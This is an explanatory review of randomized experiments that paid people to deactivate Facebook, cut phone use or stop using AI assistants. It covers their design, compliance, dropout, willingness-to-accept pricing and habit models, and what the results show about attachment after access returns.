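# What randomized digital disconnection experiments reveal about later attachment to technology

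## How disconnection experiments work and what can happen to use afterwards

A disconnection experiment randomly assigns people either to lose or limit their access to a technology for a time, or to carry on as usual or nearly so. Psychologists and economists began running these experiments on Facebook in the 2010s. Researchers have since studied Instagram, the mobile internet and, in 2026, AI assistants (general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini) in the same way. The usual method is deactivation, in which an account or service is switched off for a set period and the user can return afterwards.

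Most of these studies test whether people feel better without the technology. Because participants regain access at the end, the studies also provide evidence about later attachment, the pull that the technology still has on people after the break. Signs include how much they use the product, whether they crave it, how much money they would want for giving it up again, and any emotional bond with it. *Digital addiction*, a policy brief by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), reports that social media has over five billion users, who spend an average of more than two hours a day on it. Many people say they would prefer to spend less time, and a break might help them, have no lasting effect, or leave them keener to use it than before.

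### Why correlations do not settle the question

Heavier users of social media often report lower wellbeing. Researchers have published hundreds of papers on this correlation, but it does not show that social media use lowers wellbeing. Loneliness may lead people to open Facebook, and a low income might lead both to more time on the phone and to lower spirits. Researchers can adjust for income, age and anything else on the questionnaire, but not for factors they did not measure.

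Random assignment avoids this problem. If chance decides who quits, the two groups should start out alike on average, in ways the researchers measured and ways they did not, so a later difference too large to be chance must come from the break. Chance can still produce uneven groups, which is why careful studies also adjust for how people felt at the start. When people choose the break themselves, there is no reason to assume the groups started out alike. Calvert, Cipriani and colleagues (2025), in *Social media detox and youth mental health*, observed young adults for two weeks and then offered them an optional week off. A commentary in Psychiatric Times (2026) listed the lack of a control group among the study's limitations. Any improvement could reflect the week off, the passing of time, or the kind of person who accepts such an offer.

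Correlations between social media use and wellbeing can differ substantially from the effects found in experiments. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, surveyed Facebook users before paying some of them to leave for four weeks. In that first survey, the amount of Facebook use that the break removed was associated with wellbeing 0.23 standard deviations lower, but the break itself raised wellbeing by only 0.09 standard deviations. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, made the same kind of comparison with much larger samples from 2020. They found that correlational estimates erred in unpredictable directions and sometimes had the wrong sign, even when based on the same people over time, so shrinking every correlation by a fixed fraction would not correct them.

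The standard deviation (SD) in those figures measures the ordinary spread between people. An SD effect is the difference between the two groups divided by that spread, which lets researchers compare studies that used different questionnaires. In the 2018 Facebook experiment, for example, the break raised happiness by 0.12 points on a seven-point scale, or 0.08 SD, so one SD was about 1.5 points. SD effects in this field tend to be small. If wellbeing follows a bell curve, an effect of 0.060 SD, the 2020 estimate for Facebook, would move a person from the middle of the population to above 52.4 percent of it. This is an average, so most people could feel no effect while a few feel a large one.

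### The parts of a typical design

Researchers first recruit participants, and the wording of the advertisement matters because one for a detox attracts people who want a detox. Allcott and colleagues advertised their Facebook study as one "about internet browsing". Researchers then usually screen out light users, often those below 15 minutes a day, because a ban would change little for them. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT users give up AI assistants for two weeks. They also required participants to be willing to abstain for $40 a week.

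Researchers then nearly always pay participants to stay away, and they check compliance in different ways. In the 2018 experiment, a program looked up each quitter's public profile page about four times a day, since the page exists only while the account is active. In the 2020 study, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, switched off the accounts itself. Zhao and colleagues used a browser extension that blocked 36 AI sites and read each participant's list of recent ChatGPT conversations, including those from a phone. They had to rely on participants to report any use of rival assistants on their phones.

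The control group usually stops too, but more briefly. It stopped for a day in the 2018 Facebook study and the AI study, and for a week in the 2020 study. Both groups therefore get the same invitation and the same nuisance of switching off. Everyone believes they are in a study about quitting, so any urge to please the researchers should be similar in both groups, and people who can't face deactivation at all have equal cause to leave either one. The 2020 study offered one group $150 for six weeks away and the control group $25 for one week. This design measures only the effect of the extra time away (five weeks, in that case), so if most of the change came in the first days, the comparison would miss it.

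Among those who finished the AI study's last survey, 81 percent of the two-week group had complied fully, compared with 92 percent of the one-day group. Researchers keep everyone in their randomly assigned group, because people who manage two weeks without a chatbot differ from people who don't, and comparing only those who complied would lose the benefit of randomization. They then scale the result to account for noncompliance. Suppose, as in the 2018 experiment, that 90 percent of the treatment group and 2 percent of the control group are off the service at a typical check. Assignment has then changed whether 88 people in every hundred are off the service. If the two groups differ by 0.08 SD, the effect on a person whose use changed because of the assignment is 0.08 divided by 0.88, or about 0.09 SD.

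Dropout is harder to repair, especially when it is uneven. In the AI study, 86 percent of the two-week group completed the last survey but only 74 percent of the one-day group did, perhaps because one group was promised an $80 bonus and the other $5.71. If the loneliest controls left, the remaining controls would look too content and the break would seem less useful than it was, whereas losing the least lonely would make it seem more useful. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) tried to prevent dropout in *Digital Addiction*, a study of paid cuts in phone use. They ran two surveys before assignment so that unreliable people would lose interest early, held back most of the pay until the end, and warned that "anyone who drops out after this page can really damage the entire study". Fewer than 6 percent then left over twelve weeks. Where uneven dropout has already happened, analysts can remove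 the surplus finishers from the fuller group, once by excluding the happiest and once by excluding the unhappiest, and check whether the result holds both times.

The follow-up matters most for measuring later attachment, but samples are smaller by then. Of the 625 people in the AI study, 442 answered a survey two weeks after the break and 326 shared their ChatGPT usage records. A control group is still essential at follow-up because use changes with holidays, elections and new products, and taking part in a study can make people think about their habits. Both groups in the AI study reported less problematic use at follow-up than at the start, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have overstated the effect of the two-week break.

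### Putting a price on a break

Researchers can measure attachment by minutes of use or by willingness to accept, the smallest payment for which a person would give up a service for a set time. If asked directly for this figure, people have reason to name a high one in the hope of a higher offer. The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method, described in 1964, removes that incentive. A computer draws a hidden offer before the participant states her minimum, so her answer cannot raise it. If the offer is above her minimum, she gives up the service and receives the offered amount. If it is below, she keeps the service and receives no payment.

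The figure she names determines whether a deal takes place, but not how much she is paid. Suppose a month without Facebook is worth $60 to her. If she says $60 and the computer has drawn $80, she gets $80, a gain of $20. If she had said $100, the same draw would have produced no deal, and she would have missed that gain. If she had said $40 and the computer had drawn $50, she would have to quit for $10 less than the month is worth to her. She can never do better by naming a figure other than $60, and she may do worse.

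The 2018 experiment also used the same method to assign participants at random. About a third drew an offer of $102, nearly everyone else drew $0, and a tiny share drew a random amount up to $170, so the minimum people stated could affect what happened to them. Among people whose minimum was under $102, chance alone decided who left Facebook. Other studies use a price list, in which participants choose between keeping a feature and taking a sum of money that falls with each row. One row is picked at random, and the participant's choice in that row is carried out.

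These methods reward people for honestly stating the smallest sum they would accept, but can't ensure that people know what that sum is. Earlier experiments also found that hints about the range of offers shift the answers, so the 2018 researchers did not disclose the range. A change in the sum is therefore more informative than its level. If the sum people want for a further month away falls after a first month, and falls by more than in the control group, the break has weakened their attachment.

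### What can happen when access returns

After the restriction ends, use can stay below the control group's (a persistent reduction), go back to its level before the break (a return to baseline), or rise above either its earlier level or the control group's (a rebound). Even a steep rise from zero to the earlier level counts only as a return to baseline.

Habit formation is the best-known reason to expect a persistent reduction. Using a technology more today tends to raise later use, and cutting down now tends to lower it. In an experiment, this appears as an effect that continues after the payment ends and then fades. Habit formation differs from a self-control problem, which is using more in the moment than one would have chosen in advance. Economists call the combination of the two addiction. A person can have only the habit and be happy with it, as with a daily run, and a break that weakens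 a habit may not reduce the temptation.

People may also learn from a break how much they need a service. Someone who expected to be miserable without Facebook may find after a month that life is fine, while someone else may discover what they needed it for. Allcott and colleagues suggest a way to distinguish learning that life is fine from a weakening of habit that people foresaw. Researchers can ask participants before the break how much they would have to be paid to stay off for a second month, then ask again after the first. Participants would already have taken any change they foresaw into account in their first answer, so a lower amount the second time suggests that they were surprised.

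Several other mechanisms produce much the same usage data. *Digital Addiction* lists social contacts that weaken when a user neglects them, and everyday cues that trigger use automatically. Someone who deleted the app for the study and never reinstalled it may not have changed their tastes or learned anything.

A simpler explanation for rebound is that unmet wants build up during the break. Messages go unanswered, friends make plans in a group chat, and a user of an AI assistant may put off work until they can use it again. Robertson et al. (2023), in *Social media use attitudes detox and craving in typical and frequent users*, found that users aged 18 to 28 kept going back mainly because they wanted connection and information rather than because they craved social media itself. If that is right, much of any rebound should be catching up, which ends once the backlog is cleared, whereas a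 craving that grew during the break could last longer.

A return to baseline is the least informative of these outcomes. The break may have changed nothing, or the effects of habit and backlog may have cancelled out. Average use can also return to baseline while some people quit for good and others binge.

### A small model

Some arithmetic makes the fading and the rebound easier to see. The numbers are an illustration and not an estimate of anything. Let x be use in one period, say in minutes a day, and let S be the stock of past use, a kind of memory in which recent periods weigh most:

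x = a + h·S

S(next) = 0.5·(S + x)

Here a is the use that would occur with no past use, and h is how strongly past use affects present use. The form follows *Digital Addiction*, which estimates the value that is set to 0.5 here.

Suppose a = 70 and h = 0.3. When use is steady, the stock equals use, so x = 70 + 0.3x and x = 100. If a restriction then holds use at 40 for one period, the stock falls to 0.5 × (100 + 40) = 70. When the restriction ends, use is 70 + 0.3 × 70 = 91. The stock then rises to 0.5 × (70 + 91) = 80.5, and use rises to about 94, then 96, and gradually returns towards 100.

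For built-up wants, h is negative, so past use reduces the desire for more, as a recent meal does, and going without increases it. With a = 130 and h = −0.3, steady use is again 100. The same cut lowers the stock to 70, but the next period's use is 130 − 0.3 × 70 = 109, followed by about 103.

Learning works differently, as a lasting change in *a*. The table has a separate column for learning, in which the past has no effect, and it also includes a case in which neither *a* nor the past has an effect.

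| Period | Habit (a = 70, h = 0.3) | Unmet wants (a = 130, h = −0.3) | Learning (a drops from 100 to 90, h = 0) | No carry-over (a = 100, h = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the break | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Break | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| First period after | 91 | 109 | 90 | 100 |
| Second period after | 94 | 103 | 90 | 100 |
| Third period after | 96 | 101 | 90 | 100 |

In the first period after the break, habit and learning are almost impossible to tell apart (91 against 90), so separating them requires a second measurement. A rebound is also easy to miss, because in this model it fades faster than a habit effect of the same initial size. By the third period use is at 101, which almost any real study would record as a return to baseline. A rebound need not undo the break either. The forced period removed 60 units of use, and the rebound adds back about 14 over all later periods.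 The habit effect removes a further 26.

The strength of habit has to be measured. In the model, each unit cut from use in one period lowers use in the next by 0.15 units, whereas *Digital Addiction* estimated about 0.34 from one three-week period to the next for a set of phone apps. A model this smooth also cannot represent a person who closes an account for good.

### Reported use and logged use

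All of this assumes that researchers know how much people use the product, but they often rely on self-reports. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies Between Logged and Self-Reported Digital...* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) gathered studies that had both self-reports and logged use, meaning use recorded by a device, an app or the service. The correlation between the two was 0.38, so self-reports account for only about a seventh of the variation in logged use. The average report came within 5 percent of the average log in just 3 of 49 comparisons. Over- and under-reporting were equally common, so researchers cannot apply a standard correction. Questionnaires on "problematic" use correlated even more weakly with logged use, at 0.25.

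People can honestly misremember how much they use their phones, because they pick them up dozens of times a day for moments at a time, often while doing something else, and don't keep count. Logs are also incomplete, since a tracker on a phone doesn't record laptop use.

Random assignment reduces the problem of inaccurate recall. If both groups misjudge their use in the same way, the errors mostly add noise to the comparison rather than bias. But the break itself can change how people report their use. Someone who has just spent a month off Facebook may come to think of herself as a light user and answer accordingly. In the 2018 experiment, the people who had quit later reported 23 percent less use of the Facebook phone app than the controls. Among iPhone users who read the figure off their phone's settings, the gap was 8 percent and not statistically significant. That group was smaller,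 and iPhone owners may differ from others, so the result doesn't prove the larger figure wrong, but it is a reason to give the smaller one more weight. The AI study shows the same pattern. Two weeks after the break, the two-week group reported clearly less AI use than the controls, but the ChatGPT records of those who shared them showed no significant difference. Some of that gap could be real, since the survey asked about AI use in general and the records covered one product. A fall in reported use without a matching fall in recorded use is weak evidence that people have become less attached to the technology.

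### Who takes part, and what they expect

Fewer than one percent of the people Meta invited to the 2020 study completed it. Researchers can reweight a sample to match all users on age, education or politics, but not on readiness to quit if they haven't measured it.

Price sorts people more directly. In the 2018 experiment, 61 percent of participants would leave Facebook for less than $102, and only they entered the main comparison. Almost a fifth of all participants wanted more than $500. Those who refuse may depend on the site to run a business or reach distant family, in which case a break would harm them more than it did the volunteers. They may instead be the people with the strongest compulsion, who might gain most from a break and relapse soonest. Allcott and colleagues compared participants who had asked for more with those who had asked for less and found a clear difference in only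 one group of outcomes, political polarization. That is mildly reassuring, but everyone in the comparison had a price under $102, so applying the result to people who wanted $500 requires an assumption. This gap matters for a study of attachment because the most attached people are the most likely to be missing.

Participants also know whether they have given up Instagram, and may have theories about what that should do to them. One concern is demand effects, in which participants give the answers they think the experimenters want. At the end of the 2018 experiment, Allcott and colleagues asked people whether the researchers had an agenda. In both groups, 62 percent said no or were unsure, and the experiment's results were similar among those who thought the researchers wanted to show that Facebook is bad. But this test does not rule out the influence of participants' own hopes. Someone who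 believes in detoxes may feel better on one and sincerely say so, whatever she thinks the researchers want. Device records of behaviour after the final payment are less prone to this problem than any survey answer.

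## Four weeks without Facebook: the 2018 US election experiment

Allcott and colleagues published the 2018 Facebook experiment in the *American Economic Review* in 2020. After the four-week break, they asked participants how much they planned to use Facebook, how much they were using it nearly a month later, and how much money they would want to stay off it for another month. They also checked which accounts were still deactivated. On each measure, the people who had taken the break seemed less attached to Facebook than the controls. The evidence is weakest for phone use recorded by the device.

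### Recruitment and the break

In late September and early October 2018, the researchers showed their advertisement to about 1.9 million Facebook users. About 32,000 clicked on it, 7,455 passed the screening questions and agreed to take part, and 2,743 named a price for four weeks away and heard the computer's offer. The main comparison used the 61 percent who would leave for less than $102. Of these, 580 drew the $102 offer and had to quit for the four weeks, while 1,081 drew $0 and gave up Facebook for only a day.

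These participants differed from typical Facebook users. Half were under 30, compared with about a quarter of adult users, and Democrats outnumbered Republicans three to one. They reported spending about 75 minutes a day on Facebook, while the researchers estimated an average of 45 minutes for all users.

The break ran from 12 October to 8 November, two days after the midterm elections. Quitters could still use Messenger, Facebook's chat service, and their profile and friends list would be intact when they returned. Returning was easy and could happen by accident, because logging in to Facebook, or to another app with a Facebook login, reactivated the account. By default, Facebook also reactivated accounts after seven days. Some quitters failed to turn this setting off, and Allcott and colleagues saw a slight dip in the share of deactivated accounts on the seventh day. They used a program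 to check for reactivated accounts and email the owners, asking them to deactivate again.

The quitters' accounts were deactivated at about 90 percent of checks during the break. A few people who had gone back on purpose accounted for most of the rest. Only 7 of the 580 quitters and 17 of the 1,081 controls missed the survey at the end of the break, so dropout is a much smaller worry here than in the 2026 AI study.

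### Where the hour went

During those four weeks, the controls reported using Facebook for about 60 minutes a day, and the break freed up almost exactly that much time for the quitters. The quitters also reported spending less time on other social media, such as Instagram and Twitter (by 0.27 SD), and on the rest of the internet (by 0.14 SD). They reported spending more time watching television alone (0.17 SD), on other solitary activities away from screens (0.25 SD), and with friends and family (0.16 SD).

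The survey asked about these activities on a five-point scale from "a lot less" to "a lot more" than usual, so it can't show how many of the 60 minutes went to each. Quitters reported slightly more offline activities, such as going out to dinner, but they listed no more friends they had seen in the past week than the control group did. Participants may have avoided apps such as Spotify and Tinder because the researchers had warned that using a Facebook login elsewhere would end the deactivation. This may explain some of the drop in other online activity. Even so, most quitters do not seem to have switched to a rival that could have kept them off Facebook after the break.

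The overall wellbeing index rose by 0.09 SD. Life satisfaction improved most (0.12 SD), followed by anxiety, depression and happiness, while loneliness barely changed. Daily text messages asking how people felt at that moment also showed improvement, but the differences were too small to distinguish from chance, and there was no sign that the benefit grew over the four weeks. Allcott and colleagues cite a review of 39 trials of psychological programmes such as self-help and group training, and calculate that quitting Facebook improved wellbeing 25 to 40 percent as much as those programmes did.

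Quitters also knew less about the news. They spent eight fewer minutes a day on it, or 15 percent less, and did not make up the difference with newspapers, radio or television. Their news knowledge fell by 0.19 SD on an index that included a quiz. The control group averaged 7.26 out of 10 on that quiz, and the break lowered the score by 0.14, a real loss but one that was hard to notice in daily life. Quitters' political views also became less polarized, by 0.16 SD on an index of several measures. The researchers found no clear change in whether people voted.

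### Use after access returned

When the break ended, the controls said they planned to use Facebook 22 percent less than before the study, and the quitters planned to cut a further 21 percent. The controls had given up Facebook for only a day, so their answer shows how readily people in a study like this decide to cut down.

The next survey went out on 3 December, nearly four weeks after access returned, and asked about use of the Facebook phone app over the past seven days. Controls reported 53 minutes a day and quitters about 12 minutes less, a difference of 23 percent. Allcott and colleagues point out that this is almost exactly the extra reduction that quitters had planned. People may have kept their resolutions. They may also have remembered the resolution better than the minutes, and given an answer that fitted it. The controls' own plans are a reason for caution. Before the experiment,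 participants had reported an average of 60 minutes a day on the app, so the controls' 53 minutes amounts to a cut of about 12 percent, roughly half of what they had planned. (Not everyone answered both surveys, so this comparison is rough.)

Account checks, which do not depend on participants' memory, show how many people stayed off Facebook after the experiment. Everyone, including the controls, had to deactivate for 24 hours after the survey on 8 November, so both groups started with closed accounts. One week after the experiment ended, 11 percent of the quitters were still off Facebook, compared with 3 percent of the controls. After nine weeks, the figures were 5 percent and 2.5 percent. The break led some people to stay away for months, but they were a small minority.

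However, an active account does not necessarily mean that its owner decided to return. The seven-day default could have reactivated some accounts after the study as well as during it, and so could using a Facebook login for another app. A person might therefore be counted as having returned while hardly ever opening the site.

On 20 November the researchers also emailed everyone links to information on limiting social media use on a phone, to test whether people would take a small step towards using less. Allcott and colleagues report that 9 percent of the control group clicked on a link, and that the break raised the rate by about 4 percentage points. Clicking suggests a wish to use social media less, but it may also suggest continued attachment, since someone who no longer felt any pull would have little use for a tool that limits it.

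Combined, the four measures (plans, clicks on an email, speed of return and reported app use) fell by 0.61 standard deviations, by far the largest of the study's main effects. This does not show how much use itself fell, because plans are intentions, a click on an email is not use, and reported app use relies mostly on memory.

### The iPhone records

The December survey asked iPhone owners to copy their time on the Facebook app from their phone's usage report, while everyone else had to estimate it. Among the 526 iPhone owners who answered, quitters used the app for 3.4 minutes a day less than controls, who averaged 42.3 minutes. This 8 percent difference, mentioned earlier, is not statistically significant.

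This result is weak evidence for a persistent reduction, but it doesn't show that there was none. The 95 percent confidence interval, based on the standard error in the online appendix, runs from a fall of about 9 minutes to a rise of about 2, so a fall of a fifth and no change are both possible. A large rebound is hard to reconcile with these figures, at least by the fourth week.

In the same analysis, the average fall across all 1,219 people who answered was 11.5 minutes. This implies that the 693 people without iPhones, who relied on memory, reported a fall of very roughly 18 minutes, about five times the fall recorded for iPhone owners. Some of this gap could be a real difference between owners of different phones, but probably not all of it, since the two groups also answered different questions.

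People who stayed off Facebook may explain much of the recorded 8 percent drop in use. One week after the experiment, the share of accounts still deactivated was 8 percentage points higher among quitters than among controls, and by nine weeks the difference was 2.5 points. If those people would otherwise have been average users, their absence alone would lower the group's use by 3 to 8 percent. The rest of the group could therefore have been using Facebook about as much as before. The reported drop of 23 percent, however, would require many people who had returned to be using Facebook less.

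Even the phone's record may overstate the drop in Facebook use, since someone who deleted the app but still used the site on a laptop would appear to have quit.

### What participants said they changed

The December survey asked participants an open question about how their Facebook use had changed, if at all. The researchers counted short phrases in the answers and looked for those that one group used much more often than the other. Some version of "not changed" appeared in 19 percent of the controls' answers but only 7 percent of the quitters', while "much less" appeared in 1 percent of the controls' answers and 5 percent of the quitters'. Because the method picks the phrases that differ most between the groups from a long list, it is better at showing what kind of change people described than how common each change was.

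Quitters wrote that they had uninstalled the app, or that they now got their news from a news app on their phone. In interviews, some said they skipped the news feed and went straight to their groups, and others said they opened Facebook only on a computer. In *Mindfully Scrolling*, Baym, Wagman and Persaud studied the written answers in more detail and found that people often described how automatic their use had been, what they valued on Facebook and how it made them feel.

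Deleting the app can reduce a person's Facebook use even if they like Facebook as much as before. If changes like this caused the reduction, the break mattered mainly because it gave people a chance to make them, and a person who reinstalled the app might soon return to their old level of use. This remains possible because the survey did not measure how much of the reported fall came from people who had deleted the app.

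### Three prices for a month away

Allcott and colleagues also asked participants three times how much money they would need to stay off Facebook, using the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method each time.

| When they asked | Month the price was for | What participants knew by then |
|---|---|---|
| 11 October, before the offer | The first month | Not yet whether they would be paid to quit |
| 11 October, after the offer | The second month | Whether they would spend the first month off Facebook |
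| 8 November | The second month | What the first month had been like |

The first price determined who could enter the comparison. The second and third prices were for the same four weeks. The second, given in October, already reflected anything people foresaw, such as a weaker habit or the strain of two months in a row without Facebook. The third, given in November, should therefore have differed only if something had surprised them.

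The controls answered the same questions because the surprise might have had nothing to do with the break. The price they named for the second month rose between October and November. Some explained that they were less willing to deactivate over Thanksgiving, which they may not have thought about in October. The quitters' price fell, even though they faced the same holiday. Relative to the controls, it fell by $14 if answers above $170 are counted as $170, or by $18 if the cap is $1,000. Both drops are about 14 percent of the price the quitters named in October.

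The 14 percent drop is best read as an upper estimate of the effect. When the quitters had just heard that they would receive $102, they named a price for the second month well above their price for the first. The controls, who had just heard $0, did not. Some quitters explained that eight weeks away would require far more arrangements than four, which is a sensible reason to ask for more. Others seem to have treated the $102 as a hint about what a month was worth, an error known as anchoring. If the influence of that number wore off during the break, their price would have fallen even if they had learned nothing about life without Facebook.

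In October, the people who then quit Facebook had asked for an average of $103 to stay off it for four weeks, with answers capped at $170. After the month off, that average fell by at most $14, so they still wanted roughly $90 or more to do it again. Allcott told the American Economic Association, "People told us that they missed Facebook when they deactivated."

The price people put on giving up Facebook includes the value of keeping up with friends and groups who remain there when one person leaves, so a high price need not mean a strong compulsion. Aral, Benzell and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Social Media Network Effects*, ran choice experiments with 19,923 American users of Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and X to measure how much value comes from particular connections of this kind. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge that the prices they measured could have been quite different if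 participants' friends and family had quit too.

The price people put on Facebook and the minutes they spend on it also measure different things. Someone can give up their ten least rewarding minutes a day on Facebook and still want nearly as much money as before to lose the whole service, including birthday messages and local groups. So a modest fall in price can accompany a larger fall in use.

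### A week away that raised the price

An earlier experiment found the opposite change in how much people valued Facebook. Mosquera, Odunowo and colleagues (2018), in *The Economic Effects of Facebook*, asked students at Texas A&M University how much a week of Facebook was worth to them, then randomly assigned some to a week without it. Those who stayed off consumed less news and were less likely to report feeling depressed, much as in the 2018 election experiment. But afterwards the value they placed on Facebook was 15 percent higher, and 26 percent higher among women, from a starting value of $25 a week (Mosquera and colleagues, December 2018).

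The researchers suggested that students may have discovered how much information they were missing, or that Facebook may be addictive, so a week without it left them wanting it more. They could not distinguish between these explanations with this study.

More than 1,765 people began the study, but only 151 were randomly assigned and completed the final survey. In their final analysis, the researchers put the average value of a week of Facebook at $67, not $25, using a sample that kept a few very high answers, the largest of them $2,153. The average still rose after the restriction, but the increase was no longer statistically significant at the 5 percent level once they corrected for testing many outcomes. Students also had to accept an offer of $30 or less to reach the experimental stage, so this study, like the larger one, left out the people who valued Facebook most.

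A difference in design could also produce a rise in one study and a fall in the other, even if a break affects everyone in the same way. Mosquera and colleagues asked students for a price before the restricted week, then asked again afterward about a further week. For students who had just been off Facebook, this would be a second week in a row. They may have wanted more money because a longer absence is harder to arrange, which they could have predicted from the start. Allcott and colleagues accounted for such predictable difficulties by asking about the second month in advance. If they had compared only the first and last prices, they might also have reported a rise, because the quitters' price jumped before the break began.

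### Habit, learning and lost information

Habit formation fits much of what happened after the four-week break, including the fact that the gap in closed accounts shrank from the first week to the ninth. The shrinking gap is not strong evidence of habit, though, because people would also reopen their accounts one by one as they needed Facebook for something, such as an event invitation or a login.

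A habit that people fully understood would not explain the fall in price, because they would have allowed for it in October. Allcott and colleagues conclude that at least some of the change was unexpected. It could reflect learning or projection bias, the tendency to assume that one's future tastes will be much like today's. Someone with this bias doesn't foresee that a break will weaken their habit. Comparing the three prices can separate foreseen changes from unforeseen ones, but it can't distinguish learning from a habit that weakened unexpectedly.

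Other answers suggest that learning played a part, though not always in the same direction. About 80 percent of quitters said the break had been good for them. Yet they were slightly less inclined than the controls to agree that people who cut down on Facebook would soon realise they didn't miss it, and more of them gave answers at the extremes. One participant, a self-described introvert who spent a lot of time alone, told interviewers they felt "very cut off from people that I like". Someone like that could learn from a month away what Facebook was for. People who had thought well of Facebook at the start were less likely to cut their use afterwards, which suggests that some already had a fair idea of how the break would go.

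Quitters missed news in both studies, yet the price rose in one and fell in the other, so lost information alone cannot explain the contrast. The length of the break might. After a week, a person has unread posts and half-followed conversations waiting, but after four weeks much of that material is stale and the person may have stopped wondering about it. A craving that peaks in the first days and then fades would produce the same pattern. Both explanations are conjecture, because the studies also differed in their participants and pricing questions, and no participant in either study gave a price both after one week and after four.

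The fall in price is better supported than the rise because it comes from about 1,600 people instead of 151, and from a design that accounts for what participants expected. The evidence that they went on to use Facebook much less is weaker, because the largest estimate depends on memory and the phone records are too imprecise to confirm it.

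## Paying people to cut back and letting them set their own limits

The 2018 Facebook experiment had too few phone records to show whether any cut in use lasted. Two years later, Allcott and colleagues ran the experiment behind *Digital Addiction*, in which an app logged every participant's phone use for fifteen weeks. Nobody had to quit, but for three weeks some participants could earn money by using certain apps less. Some got a tool for setting their own daily time limits, which they could keep until the study ended. The payment arm shows what happens to use after an incentive stops, and the limit arm shows whether people will restrict themselves without being paid.

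### Participants and measurement

The study ran from March to July 2020. Its Facebook and Instagram advertisements, which did not mention phones or social media, reached about 3.3 million people, and the analysis included 1,933. All were Americans aged 18 to 64, and all had Android phones because outside developers could not build the limit tool for iPhones. Their average age was 34, and two-thirds had a college degree, compared with 30 percent of US adults. The researchers excluded the roughly 5 percent of those surveyed who already used an app to limit their phone time, so the sample lacks some of the people who had most clearly felt the need for one.

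The study's own app, Phone Dashboard, recorded every five seconds which app was on the screen. At the start, participants spent about five and a half hours a day on their phones, including 153 minutes on six apps that people in pilot studies had found especially tempting: Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Because browsers are on the list, those minutes include time spent reading recipes or checking a bank balance, though the researchers usually describe their results as being about social media.

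In the first survey, 42 percent of participants said they used their phone the right amount. Nearly everyone else said they used it too much, and these people wanted to cut their use by an average of 34 percent. A randomly chosen quarter of participants could then earn the payment, and a separate random draw gave 60 percent the limit tool, so some people had both. Having both did not make either one significantly more or less effective.

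### Three weeks of payment

Participants earned $50 for each hour by which their average daily use of the six apps over 20 days fell below a benchmark, up to $150. This came to $2.50 for every hour of use avoided. The benchmark was the person's earlier daily average, rounded up to a whole hour. Someone who had averaged two hours and twenty minutes had a benchmark of three hours, and would have earned about $33 without changing anything. Each hour they cut from their usual use would still have earned them another $2.50 until they reached the cap, as 13 percent of participants did.

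| Period | Reduction compared with the unpaid group (minutes a day) | 95 percent confidence interval | Share of the paid reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks of payment | 56 | 50 to 62 | 100 percent |
| First three weeks after payment | 19 | 14 to 25 | 34 percent |
| Next three weeks | 12 | 7 to 18 | 22 percent |

While the payment lasted, participants cut their use by 39 percent, or 56 minutes a day. They were paid $2.50 for each hour they gave up, so that time can't have been worth much to them. They could choose which minutes to give up, unlike the people who in 2018 named a price for a month without Facebook.

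The last reduction, of 12 minutes or about 8 percent, is the average over the fourth, fifth and sixth weeks after payment ended. In their 2026 policy brief, Allcott and colleagues describe it less exactly, as the effect six weeks after payment ended.

The remaining effect shrank by a little over a third from one period to the next. If it kept shrinking at that rate, it would be about 8 minutes in the following three weeks and 5 in the three after that. The reductions after the payments ended would then eventually add up to nearly as much time as the reduction while people were being paid. This projection rests on only two measurements, each with a wide margin of error.

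### Why this points to habit

The payment arm tests habit formation directly. Payment was randomly assigned, and phones recorded how much people used them after the payments ended. Unlike the largest estimate from 2018, the result does not depend on people's memory. Dropout was also about equal in the two groups.

Inertia is a less likely explanation here than in the Facebook study, where some people may have stayed away simply because their account was closed. The paid participants still used the six apps for almost an hour and a half a day during the three weeks of payment, so they had no account to reopen, although some may have deleted an app and not reinstalled it.

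The paid participants don't seem to have moved their use elsewhere. Allcott and colleagues found no detectable increase in time on other phone apps during the paid weeks, and participants reported spending 8 minutes a day less on the same six services on other devices. Pent-up demand didn't cause a lasting rebound, since use stayed below the unpaid group's in both periods after the payment. However, a three-week average could hide a day or two of catching up.

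The experiment does not show what the habit consists of. Participants might have learned that they could do without some of their scrolling, but if that learning had lasted, their use would have stayed equally low instead of drifting back up. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge that people might learn something and later forget it, which would look just like a fading habit. The confidence intervals for the two periods after payment also overlap, so the fading is less certain than the reduction.

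Participants predicted that the payment would cut their use by 52 minutes a day, close to the actual 56. They also expected part of the reduction to last and, if anything, overestimated how much. Yet they hardly prepared, even though the researchers had announced the payment three weeks early and cutting down in advance would have made the paid weeks easier. According to the researchers' model, people who took full account of their habits would have cut their use by about 16 minutes a day shortly before the payment began. Participants cut theirs by only 2 minutes in the second half of the waiting period, when a head start would have helped most.

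Allcott and colleagues conclude that people know about their habits but act as if they weren't paying attention to them. Someone may well agree that heavy use this week will make next week harder, and still not cut back.

### Limits without payment

People with the limit tool could set a daily time limit for any app on their phone. New limits and changes to old ones took effect the next day, so people had to decide in advance. Phone Dashboard warned them five minutes and one minute before their time ran out, then blocked the app. Economists call a tool like this a commitment device because people use it to restrict their own later choices.

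Nobody paid participants to set limits, but 89 percent at some point set one low enough that it would have reduced their earlier use. In the last three weeks of the study, which began three weeks after the final survey, 78 percent still had such a limit. Over twelve weeks, people with the tool used the six apps 22 minutes less per day than people without it, a 16 percent reduction. The difference was still 19 minutes in the final week, so the effect was not just due to the tool's novelty.

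The limits participants set would have cut their use by 53 minutes a day across all apps if applied to their earlier use without exceptions. That is much more than the actual reduction, and Allcott and colleagues attribute most of the difference to participants overriding their limits.

Participants also spent 12 more minutes a day on apps outside the six, roughly half the time the limits had saved, so their total phone time fell by only about 10 minutes. They reported using the six services for about 4 more minutes a day on other devices, although this estimate relies on memory and is borderline statistically significant. The payment caused no such shift on the phone, and the researchers leave explaining the difference to later work.

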